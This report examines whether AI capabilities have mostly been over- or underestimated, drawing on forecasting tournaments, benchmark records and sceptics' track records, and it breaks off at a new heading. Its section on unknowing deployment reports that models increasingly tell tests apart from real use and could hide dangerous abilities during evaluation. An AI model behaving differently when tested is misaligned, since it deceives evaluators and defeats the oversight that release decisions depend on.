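# Whether capability surprises in AI have run mostly upward or downward

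## What a capability surprise is and why its direction matters

A capability surprise is a gap between what someone expected an artificial intelligence (AI) system to be able to do by a certain date and what it could do by then. Such gaps run in both directions. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for secondary-school students, which was enough for a gold medal. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, had given that outcome a 2.3% chance in 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Driverless taxis are the usual example of a downward surprise. They now carry paying passengers, but they arrived years later than their makers had announced.

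The direction of these errors matters for safety because developers decide whether to release a system based partly on what they believe it can and cannot do. Sceptics argue that developers and commentators expect too much of AI far more often than too little. If so, a system should rarely have a dangerous ability that its own developer did not expect.

### The parts of a surprise

A capability is what an AI system can do when someone uses it competently, whether or not anyone does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines the word similarly and adds that a capability holds "in specific conditions". Conditions matter because the same model can often solve harder problems when its operator gives it more computing power to work out an answer. Capability is also separate from use, so a hospital's decision not to buy a diagnostic system is no evidence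 of how well the system diagnoses.

A surprise requires an observer, a stated expectation, a date and an outcome. For the Olympiad, the observers were superforecasters in a tournament that ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. They stated their expectation as a probability, and the July 2025 contest provided the date and outcome. For robotaxis, the observers were the makers themselves, who predicted a driverless service by a specific year.

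Much talk about AI lacks one of these parts. A prediction without a date can never fail, because the system could always arrive later. When nobody writes an expectation down, people tend to remember it as closer to what happened. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* opens with the related complaint that papers routinely call AI progress fast, but few specify how fast or whether people expected it. Bets avoid the problem because the two sides must agree on terms before either can collect. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) mentions a bet he made with a friend in 2010 about the future of autonomous vehicles. Lee won the bet when it came due in March 2026.

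The surprise is upward when the system could do more than the observer expected, or could do it sooner, and downward when it could do less or did it later.

Whether a surprise is upward or downward depends on the observer as well as the system, and one event can surprise people by very different amounts. Domain experts in the 2022 tournament gave Olympiad gold 8.6%, which was still low but almost four times the superforecasters' figure. Fifteen forecasters answering Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* had a median date of November 2025. (An LLM, or large language model, is an AI model trained mainly on text.) Their question was about public models, while the models that won gold in July were experimental and not yet public. After the contest, Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the result revealed little,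 because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything a system had solved. So the result was a large upward surprise to forecasters in 2022 but close to what people watching the models of 2025 expected.

A probability is also a weaker commitment than a flat prediction. A calibrated forecaster who gives 2.3% to many separate events should see about one in 43 of them happen. One such event is evidence against the forecaster, but only weak evidence until other events suggest the same error.

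### Forecasts, claims about present systems, and measurements

Three kinds of statement often get mixed together in arguments about whether people expect too much of AI.

A forecast concerns a system that does not exist yet. In November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all moved their forecasts for a "superhuman AI researcher" to 2027. The term means, roughly, AI that a company would rather keep than its best human researchers. The most bullish of them had previously given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The 2027 forecast may turn out right or wrong, and nobody can yet classify it as an upward or downward surprise. But they had already been surprised by an estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI development at the time of writing, which they called "very unexpected".

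People can misjudge what AI systems can do now, as well as what future systems will do. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) responded to the same evidence by writing that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised, which is an upward surprise about existing systems. This kind of error is more relevant to dangerous releases than a forecasting error, because a developer about to release a model is judging a system it already has. Errors in 2022 forecasts of what AI would do in 2025 are only indirect evidence about whether Google DeepMind or OpenAI misjudged their own finished models.

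A measurement is the result of a test on a current system. Most measurements of AI come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Bengio and colleagues note, for example, that leading models scored above 80% on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. An accurate score can still mislead about capability, because the test questions may have been in the model's training data, or the tasks may be tidier than the work they represent. The degree to which a benchmark score predicts performance on real work is called its transfer. People who disagree about AI progress often accept the same score but disagree about its transfer.

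The time horizon is the measurement that comes up most often in these disputes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, defines it as the length of task at which an AI agent will succeed with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. The length of a task is the time it takes a skilled human, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

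Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. They timed people with relevant expertise on two existing collections of tasks and on 66 new, shorter ones, had models attempt the same tasks, and related each model's success to the human times. The usual curve has this form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is a positive number that sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Kwa and colleagues put h at around 110 minutes for o3, an OpenAI model. Setting p to 0.8 gives a horizon of h divided by 4^(1/β), which is always shorter than h, sometimes by a lot. For the best software agents of late 2025, Bengio and colleagues give just over two hours at 50% and 25 minutes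 at 80%. Correct horizons for the same model can therefore differ widely depending on the success rate used.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research and development are rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

A time horizon is a rough measure of capability. METR (2026) cautioned in January that its error bars had historically been a factor of about two in each direction, and that they were wider for the newest models. Horizons also vary by type of work, and METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight than for software tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30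 minutes. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) objects more broadly that no existing scale of AI capability has equal units. Scores can usually show that one model is better than another, but not how many times better. The direction of a surprise is therefore usually more reliable than its size. We can easily check whether a model beat a forecast of its score on a particular benchmark, but there is no agreed way to decide whether a 20-point miss on that benchmark outweighs a five-year delay in robotaxis. Any claim that surprises "mostly" run one way depends on how they are weighed.

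### The argument about unknowing deployment

Unknowing deployment means releasing or relying on a system that has a dangerous ability its developer does not know about. The closest source for the worry is Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, who call the root of it the "unexpected capabilities problem". They note that a developer might deploy a dangerous model "knowingly or not". The argument has four steps:

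1. Developers cannot fully foresee what a trained model will be able to do.
2. Tests before release may miss an ability.
3. The developer releases the system, or begins to rely on it, believing that the ability is absent.
4. The ability proves dangerous, and serious harm follows.

Developers train a large AI model on vast amounts of data and then find out what it has learned. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) describes how a model's overall error on its training task falls predictably as developers scale it up, while its specific abilities appear unpredictably. Anderljung and colleagues cite arithmetic puzzles, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi as skills that seemed to appear suddenly in larger models, though they acknowledge that researchers dispute how real the suddenness is. Older systems did not have this problem. *Unsolved Problems in ML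 Safety* (2021) gives the example of models trained on images of handwritten digits, which can do little more than classify digits.

Testing reduces the uncertainty but doesn't remove it. A general-purpose model could be good at far more tasks than anyone can check. Test results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance. Users of early language models found that asking for step-by-step reasoning improved the answers considerably, and Anderljung and colleagues list other ways to add ability after release, such as further training or access to a search engine. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could stay hidden during testing. They add that it is hard to show with high confidence that a system *cannot* do something.

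Release decisions rely on findings that a system lacks dangerous capabilities. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one built on an "inability argument" that the system poses no unacceptable risk because it is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. The direction of error is crucial because a developer who overestimates the system will lose money and time by holding back something harmless or adding unnecessary safeguards, while one who underestimates it will accept a false inability argument.

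Developers sometimes release a model knowing that they are unsure whether it is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Deployment is unknowing when developers never considered whether the model had a dangerous capability, or when their tests wrongly indicated that it did not.

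The last step concerns what happens after deployment. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) points out that some risks exist only outside the laboratory, for instance when a model interacts with other systems or when malicious users find a use nobody had considered. According to *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), some capabilities are discovered long after deployment. By then the developer may be unable to withdraw the model, because it cannot recall a model whose files anyone can download.

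Sceptics dispute the first step. They say that developers' errors are mostly overestimates, so a developer probably expects too much of a new model, and the model is unlikely to have abilities beyond those expectations. If that is right, there is less for tests to miss. The rest of the argument is unaffected, because the claim does not make tests more thorough or a missed ability less harmful. The claim also has to hold for developers judging their own systems, which bad predictions by journalists or investors would not establish. It is a separate question whether a record of mostly overestimates would be enough to defeat the first step, since a single serious underestimate could do great harm.

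Grey and Segerie (2025) argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that unpredictability makes every other AI risk worse. They say experts keep underestimating how soon new abilities will arrive, so safety measures keep arriving late.

### Three views of the record

One view is that people have mostly overestimated AI, because influential forecasts and benchmarks run far ahead of what AI systems can do in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) is a recent statement of this view. The opposing view is that people have mostly underestimated AI, because AI systems have repeatedly reached difficult milestones sooner than experts and forecasters predicted. A third view is that people have done both, because AI's abilities are uneven, a pattern often called the jagged frontier. A model excels at some tasks and fails at others that people find no harder, so observers overestimate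 or underestimate it depending on the task they have in mind.

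## The case that AI has mostly been overestimated

Researchers, companies and journalists have been predicting human-level machines since the 1950s, and the dates they gave have passed without such machines appearing. Sceptics argue that these errors share a cause, which still leads people to overestimate AI.

### Early promises and the AI winters

In 1958 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 29 years after the deadline. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would largely be solved within a generation. A 1970 magazine article quoted Minsky as expecting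 a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. This is the best-known prediction of the period, but it is weaker evidence because he later disputed the quotation, according to Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026).

Funding fell when AI did not deliver the promised results, and researchers call such periods AI winters. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had fallen far short of its promises, and most British AI research soon lost its funding. The US Defense Department's research agency also cut back during the 1970s. A second winter came in the late 1980s, after a boom in expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. In *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a 2025 public conversation between the computer scientists Narayanan and Melanie Mitchell, Mitchell explains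 that engineers interviewed doctors and wrote down what they said, but much of what a doctor knows is tacit, so the rules left out knowledge that the job depends on.

The famous promises came from the field's leaders, and their colleagues were more cautious, so a history of those promises overstates what the field as a whole expected. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reproduce a poll that the AI researcher Donald Michie published in 1973. Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take to build a machine with adult human intelligence. The most common answer, given by 25%, was more than 50 years, while only 18% chose 20 years or less. At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of respondents said machines would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41%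 said they never would.

Lists of failed predictions have a similar bias. Keenable collected 29 AI predictions, one per forecaster, whose deadlines had passed unmet by August 2026. Among the 12 from the past decade, only one forecaster had been too pessimistic. But the inclusion rules almost guarantee that result, because a system that arrives early misses no deadline. The list is good evidence that prominent people often promise too much, but it can't show how often AI arrived sooner than people expected.

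### Why the errors might keep running one way

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once directed MIT's AI laboratory, attributes the pattern to incentives. Brooks (2025) writes that hype draws venture capital to whatever promises an impossibly large payoff and young researchers to fashionable topics. People then follow the herd because they fear missing out, or looking stupid later for having been pessimists. Brooks has also written that each new group of promoters sincerely believes it has solved AI for good.

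The press repeats the claims. In February 2011 IBM's Watson program beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the *New York Times* reported IBM's plans for a physician's assistant that might be ready in as little as 18 months. Brooks remembers doctors and health executives asking him about the future of medicine. He says nearly the same story appeared about ChatGPT more than a decade later.

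Readers then infer too much from what they have seen. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) traces the failed predictions to what Brooks called, in a 2017 essay, the seven deadly sins of predicting AI. One is confusing performance with competence. A person who can say what is happening in a photograph can usually answer many other questions about the scene, so people assume, perhaps wrongly, that a program that captions photographs can too. Mitchell makes the same point about models that pass the bar exam, and adds that people in the 1960s already attributed understanding to ELIZA, a very simple chatbot.

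Experts make a version of this mistake too. Arvind Narayanan describes a researcher who picks a benchmark that captures a tiny part of a job, sees scores rise quickly, assumes the trend will continue and concludes that AI will take the whole job in three years. His example is Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning (the method behind today's AI models), who said in 2016 that deep learning would obviously be better than radiologists within five years. Brooks replies that we need more radiologists than ever, although demand for radiologists is only indirect evidence about whether the software reads scans better. Narayanan also compares AI to the car industry before independent crash tests, when only manufacturers judged their products.

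Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor made the argument at book length in *AI Snake Oil* (2024). They use the phrase for AI that does not and cannot work as its sellers advertise. Their harshest criticism is of software marketed as predicting what individuals will do, such as which defendants will commit another crime. They hold companies, researchers and journalists jointly responsible for the hype.

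Few people check whether AI predictions came true by their deadlines. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human around the end of 2025. In August 2026 he predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, offered Musk a million-dollar bet both times and got no answer. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), Marcus complains that most of the media did not know what to do about the moved date.

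This account fits people who have something to sell better than it fits people who forecast for accuracy, such as the superforecasters who underestimated how well AI would do at the Mathematical Olympiad. It also doesn't show what developers privately believe, since a company can exaggerate in public while its engineers' own estimate of the model is realistic or too low.

### Brooks's dated predictions

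Among sceptics' predictions, Brooks's are the easiest to check. On January 1, 2018, he published a list covering self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and he promised to score it every January until 2050. He predicted that each development would happen "no earlier than" a certain year, "by" a certain year, or not in his lifetime, by which he meant not before 2050.

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) found that his 2018 predictions had held up well, but that overall he had been "a little too optimistic". Many readers had thought him very pessimistic in 2018, so his excess optimism is the strongest evidence in his record for the sceptical view. For example, he had thought that from 2025 onwards a laboratory might demonstrate a robot carrying a parcel from a van into a house, but by 2026 he had seen nothing close. He had also expected conversational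 agents with long-term memory to be in use by 2025, and he judged that LLMs did not yet qualify.

His largest admitted surprise was in spaceflight. SpaceX had launched its Falcon 9 rocket 46 times when he made his list and 582 times by January 2026, and Brooks had not foreseen anything like that growth. He gives himself mixed marks on LLMs. In 2018 he predicted that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027 and would come from research already in print. Both parts were right, but he writes that he had "no idea it would be LLMs", and he did not anticipate what they would be able to do.

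In mid-2026, Brooks scored seven more of his predictions ahead of their dates. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) counts six as correct, all of which say "no earlier than". The seventh, which he missed, said that tourist flights to the edge of space would run more than once a week by 2026. Most of the seven were about adoption or business, including electric car sales, city bans on human drivers and space tourism. Only two, on robots that help elderly people and robots that deliver parcels, were mainly about what a machine can do.

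Brooks also scores his own predictions. When something seems to have arrived much earlier than he expected, he can classify it as "hemming and hawing" if he judges that it isn't what people had promised. His main example is driverless taxis, which get help from remote staff. The distinction is reasonable, but it lets him avoid counting some upward surprises.

His less formal warnings about AI have done worse. *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reported that he said in January 2024 that another AI winter might be "just around the corner". Two years later he described massive investment and the craziest hype of his fifty years in the field. In January 2025 he wrote that AI was not about to eliminate coding as a job or replace scientists. Those statements are about jobs, and they can stay true even as the software improves enormously. But anyone who had read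 Brooks's list as a guide to capability would have underestimated the gains in AI research ability that METR reported in November 2026.

### Marcus and the audit of his claims

By his own count, Marcus got 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 right. *25 AI Predictions for 2025* (Marcus, 2025) opens with the prediction that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, would not arrive that year. The second prediction was that no single system would solve more than four of ten hard tasks from a wager with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. Anyone can check that prediction because it has a number and a date. Other verdicts in his review depend on judgement, such as that GPT-5 was "underwhelming" or that the industry's economics looked dubious.

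A much larger audit, *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (davegoldblatt, 2026), reached a milder conclusion. It scored 2,218 testable claims from 474 posts Marcus had published since May 2022 against the evidence as of March 2, 2026. Among the claims that could be checked, Marcus was right more often than wrong, and he did best when specific and technical. In a discussion on frontpage, a site that mirrors the Hacker News forum, davegoldblatt reported that the evidence supported 57% of 120 claims about hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up, and contradicted 41% of 63 claims about an AI bubble. He said the claims that deep learning was hitting a wall fared worst, and that Marcus made more of them even as contradicting evidence accumulated.

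The audit is weak evidence. AI models did the scoring, no human verified the verdicts, and the main dataset doesn't record the evidence behind each one. The audit's creator accepted that it was closer to a structured first draft than a final verdict. Readers also found claims marked "supported" that nobody would dispute, such as that a cat in a generated picture should not have a human hand. A critic can get a high percentage of supported claims by mixing a few bold claims with hundreds of safe ones, so the breakdown by subject is more useful than the total.

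That breakdown matches an older dispute. Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes about forecasting and AI, had pointed out that later models soon fixed most of the errors Marcus listed in OpenAI's GPT models. Alexander's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* quotes Marcus's reply that the chance of a correct answer had gone up but the underlying problem remained. Both claims can be true. Marcus was often right that a model had a flaw and that its successors would have the same kind of flaw, but he was less reliable at predicting how much those successors could do despite it.

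The same ambiguity affects his most important claim, that scaling (making models larger and training them on more data) would stop working. *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, February 2025) argued that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI after investments of around half a trillion dollars. Critics reply that scaling plainly had not stopped working, and *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* points to reasoning models, which add extra training to an LLM and can double-check their work. Marcus could answer that the extra training is a different method and so supports him. But the method behind the improvement doesn't matter to the question of whether people overestimated what AI systems would be able to do.

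His predictions for 2026 were also mixed. He predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that household robots would be "all demo and very little product", which agrees with what Brooks reported in the middle of the year. He was less successful in predicting that people would remember 2025 as the peak of the bubble, though he had allowed that valuations might rise again first. Marcus (2026) did not announce that the bubble "may finally have popped" until November 2026. Even if it had, a fall in share prices reflects what investors expect to earn and does not change what AI systems can do.

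### Luu's audit of Ed Zitron

Ed Zitron makes bolder claims. He runs a public relations firm and writes a newsletter with more than 80,000 subscribers, according to a *Wired* profile excerpted in Tsai (2026), *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions*. Media outlets now regularly turn to him for the view that AI is of little use. In 2022, the programmer Dan Luu checked the predictions of well-known futurists and found them mostly wrong, and in 2026 he checked Zitron's in the same way.

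In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions without favouring right or wrong ones, then read or skimmed the posts himself. He removed predictions that nobody could test and those that were bound to come true, such as that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, which any company with costs above its revenue must do. He concluded that Zitron's predictions and the reasoning behind them were wrong.

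Two of Zitron's errors were about business and adoption. He called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024, but its revenue grew by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026. He also said Google's forecast of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that the chief executive should lose his job over it, but Gemini reached 750 million. On capability, Zitron argued in 2024 that hallucinations would not improve and that models had therefore reached their ceiling. As a counterexample, Luu cites a new text search engine that he had AI write with a few minutes of human effort. He thinks the project would once have cost more than a million dollars in programmers' time.

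Luu writes with open contempt for Zitron and expects that his own post contains errors, but the revenue and user figures don't depend on his opinion. He quotes the programmer Michał Zalewski to argue that strong opinions without nuance attract the largest audiences, and Zitron is one of Zalewski's examples. Sceptics as well as companies can therefore benefit from exaggeration, which complicates the incentive account of hype. Luu is critical of optimists too. Admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil credit him with 86% accuracy, but Luu checked the same predictions and got 7%.

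### How much a correct "not yet" is worth

Many of the sceptics' successes are predictions that something will not happen by a certain date. How much credit the sceptics deserve for them depends on what other people expected. Suppose a sceptic gives a 99% chance that human-level AI will not arrive this year, and an enthusiast gives 80%. If it does not arrive, the result favours the sceptic by 0.99/0.80, or about 1.2 to 1. If it does, the result favours the enthusiast by 0.20/0.01, or 20 to 1. A correct prediction of this kind is therefore weak evidence against a moderate enthusiast, and one failure would outweigh many successes.

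It is stronger evidence against someone like Musk, who predicted in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Brooks's predictions also deserve more credit than they might seem to now, because in 2018 many executives were promising driverless cars within a few years. Only an upward surprise can prove a "no earlier than" prediction wrong, so when Brooks's hold, they show that in those areas the machines did not arrive sooner than a careful sceptic expected. But his list is mostly about machines that move through the physical world, and the fastest progress since 2022 has been in software.

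The sceptics did worse when they predicted that progress would stop. Zitron predicted a ceiling on models, Marcus predicted a wall, and Brooks thought an AI winter might be close. Results from 2026 made these errors larger, though the prediction of "no AGI in 2025" still holds. The record supports the claim that enthusiasts' dates are too early. It gives much less support to the claim that AI systems rarely do more than people expect, which the argument about dangerous releases depends on.

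### What the sceptics say about risk

The best-known sceptics still regard AI as risky. In September, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejected the idea that AI might wipe out humanity by 2030, but wrote that AI posed many real risks and was already doing harm. A month later, in *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, Marcus (2026) listed phishing, disinformation, surveillance and a wave of hacks. Brooks argues that companies cannot simply release LLMs as they come from training and will have to box them in. Both writers see danger in a system that is less reliable than people believe. The inference that overestimation makes unknowing deployment unlikely is better attributed to others who draw on their record than to Marcus or Brooks.

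The hacking wave also poses a problem for the sceptical view. In the 2025 conversation, Narayanan played down the fear that AI would find software flaws better than people do, because automated tools had been doing so for a decade or two. He thought that in many cases AI did not change the balance between attackers and defenders. By October 2026, Marcus was writing about a "deluge of hacks" and reporting that AI agents were attacking American banks. The attackers' advantage may be temporary, and Marcus cites a security specialist at Anthropic who thinks the worst might last only a year or two. Still, Narayanan seems to have been too confident in playing down an ability that can do serious harm.

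Mitchell accepts the first step of the argument about unknowing deployment. She told the Princeton audience that even the engineers who made ChatGPT don't fully understand why it behaves as it does.

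## The case that AI has mostly been underestimated

Forecasts recorded in advance can show how often AI arrived early, which a list of missed deadlines can't. A score predicted for a certain date can turn out to be too high or too low. Since 2021, several groups have collected such forecasts from professional forecasters, AI researchers and the public. On questions about what AI systems would be able to do, most of the wrong forecasts were too low, and the largest errors were in mathematics.

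### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, opened a contest to predict the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two were MATH, a set of competition problems with free-form answers, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two tested how well systems recognise actions in video and classify images altered to fool them. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities, and each question had a $5,000 prize pool.

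The best system then scored 6.9% on MATH. Forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and more than 50% by 2025, and Steinhardt thought these forecasts were aggressive. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported that the score had reached 50.3% by June 2022, three years earlier than forecasters expected it to pass 50%. MMLU reached about 68%, against a forecast of 57.1%. Video recognition improved somewhat faster than forecasters expected, and resistance to altered images improved somewhat more slowly.

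The forecasters had given a full probability distribution for each score, and the MATH and MMLU results both fell in the far tails. The MATH miss was partly bad luck with timing. The record came from Minerva, a language model trained further on mathematical text, which was published on the date the forecasts were for. If it had come out a day later, the 2022 forecast would have been slightly too high. But the forecasters expected only about 21% by June 2023, and Minerva would have beaten that by a wide margin.

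Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland, a participant, told Steinhardt that the limit might explain his MMLU miss, but that the MATH result would very likely have exceeded his 95th percentile anyway. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, which could enter any distribution. Samotsvety gave roughly a one in four chance that the MATH score would be above 50.3% in 2026, a level it reached in 2022.

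A year later, forecasters who had studied the subject did better. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports a MATH record of 69.6%, which fell at the 41st percentile of the forecast Steinhardt had published in July 2022, so he had expected slightly more. The MMLU result fell at his 66th percentile. Forecasters on the site Metaculus did about as well, while Hypermind's were again far too low on MMLU. So forecasters who had just seen a large miss could correct for it, at least over one year and on two tests.

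The contest banned calculators because a program that tries a thousand answers can solve many competition problems without much mathematical insight. A reader pointed out that GPT-4 reached 84.3% soon afterwards when it could write and run code. The official record was therefore lower than what the same model could achieve with ordinary tools.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put 172 questions to its superforecasters and domain experts, and 38 of these had answers by mid-2025. Four concerned AI tests. Besides MATH, MMLU and Olympiad gold, there was QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long texts. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, reports the probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

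| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four misses are related, because if AI in general improves faster than a forecaster expects, all four scores will probably exceed the forecast together. The table is best read as strong evidence of one shared error about the pace of progress.

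In the first round of the tournament, superforecasters put their 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score at 55%, according to Steinhardt, who attributes this to their failure to foresee Minerva. They raised their forecasts in the second round. The record passed 55% in 2023, so if they had kept their original forecasts, the 2024 result would have exceeded their 95th percentile.

These forecasters underestimated AI but overestimated climate technology, so they do not simply expect too little of every technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes.

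Superforecasters expected less change than experts did in both fields. This made their forecasts more accurate than the experts' on hydrogen and carbon capture, but less accurate on AI. Expecting slow change may work well for many subjects and still fail badly in a field that is moving unusually fast.

Across all 38 questions, individual participants did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Their accuracy on these questions was also almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risks, including the risk from AI. Correctly predicting the MATH score therefore does not make someone a special authority on whether AI will be catastrophic.

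### The expert panel

In June 2025 the same institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which collects forecasts every month. Its 339 experts come from computer science, industry, economics and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

The panel's first survey covered FrontierMath, a set of several hundred original problems that usually take expert mathematicians hours or days. The best model at the time had solved 19%. Later surveys covered the time horizon at 80% reliability and the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test. The table compares the median expert's forecasts with the results.

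| Question | Median expert forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 31% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2027 | 55% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | at least 33% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2030 | 33% | at least 33% |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

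Experts underestimated progress on FrontierMath mildly in 2025 and severely by September 2026. For 2025, the median expert gave about a one in four chance to a score above 41.3%, and the record at year's end was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) reports a score of 94% in September 2026, which is above the median expert's 75th percentile for the end of 2030. Only 23% of experts had expected a score of 90% or more by the end of 2030, and *Introducing LEAP* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) puts the share of the public at 6%.

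The old forecasts and the new scores refer to slightly different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems, according to the page for *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The corrections may have raised the scores models could reach, since a correct solution can be marked wrong if the answer key is faulty. But they are unlikely to account for most of a rise from about 41% to 94%.

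Sources disagree about how well models did on LiveCodeBench Pro. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, when the survey closed on December 20, 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on that year's third-quarter problems. Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025. A reader of the institute's post noted that the set had only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and solving eight would have given 53%. The benchmark's problems also change over time, so the most likely explanation is that the two scores come from different models or different problem sets.

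With so few problems, each one is worth almost seven points, and chance could easily move a score by ten. The same reader observed that four earlier models had each solved one problem, and together had solved three different ones, so GPT-5.2's lead over their combined results was smaller than its lead over any single model. Even so, the median expert expected a score of 33% at the end of 2030, and the institute says the 2026 question will resolve at 33% or higher.

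The time-horizon forecasts became outdated the fastest. Panellists answered between April 20 and May 11, 2026, and the best published figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours by the end of the year and the median member of the public expected 3. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the progress the panel expected over eight months had already happened.

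The institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters on its panel twice, nine months apart, where AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a ten-level scale of important technologies. The average answer rose by 0.20 levels among experts and by 0.39 among superforecasters. But while 15% of participants raised their answer by more than a full level, 11% lowered theirs by that much.

Of the panel's 76 industry experts, 20 worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. *Introducing LEAP* compares the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and finds differences between the groups about as rarely as chance would produce them. Industry staff as a group therefore shared the low expectations. This is some evidence against the idea that working in AI leads people to expect too much of it, although 20 people are a small sample, and forecasting the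 whole field is a different task from judging one's own finished model.

### What AI researchers expected

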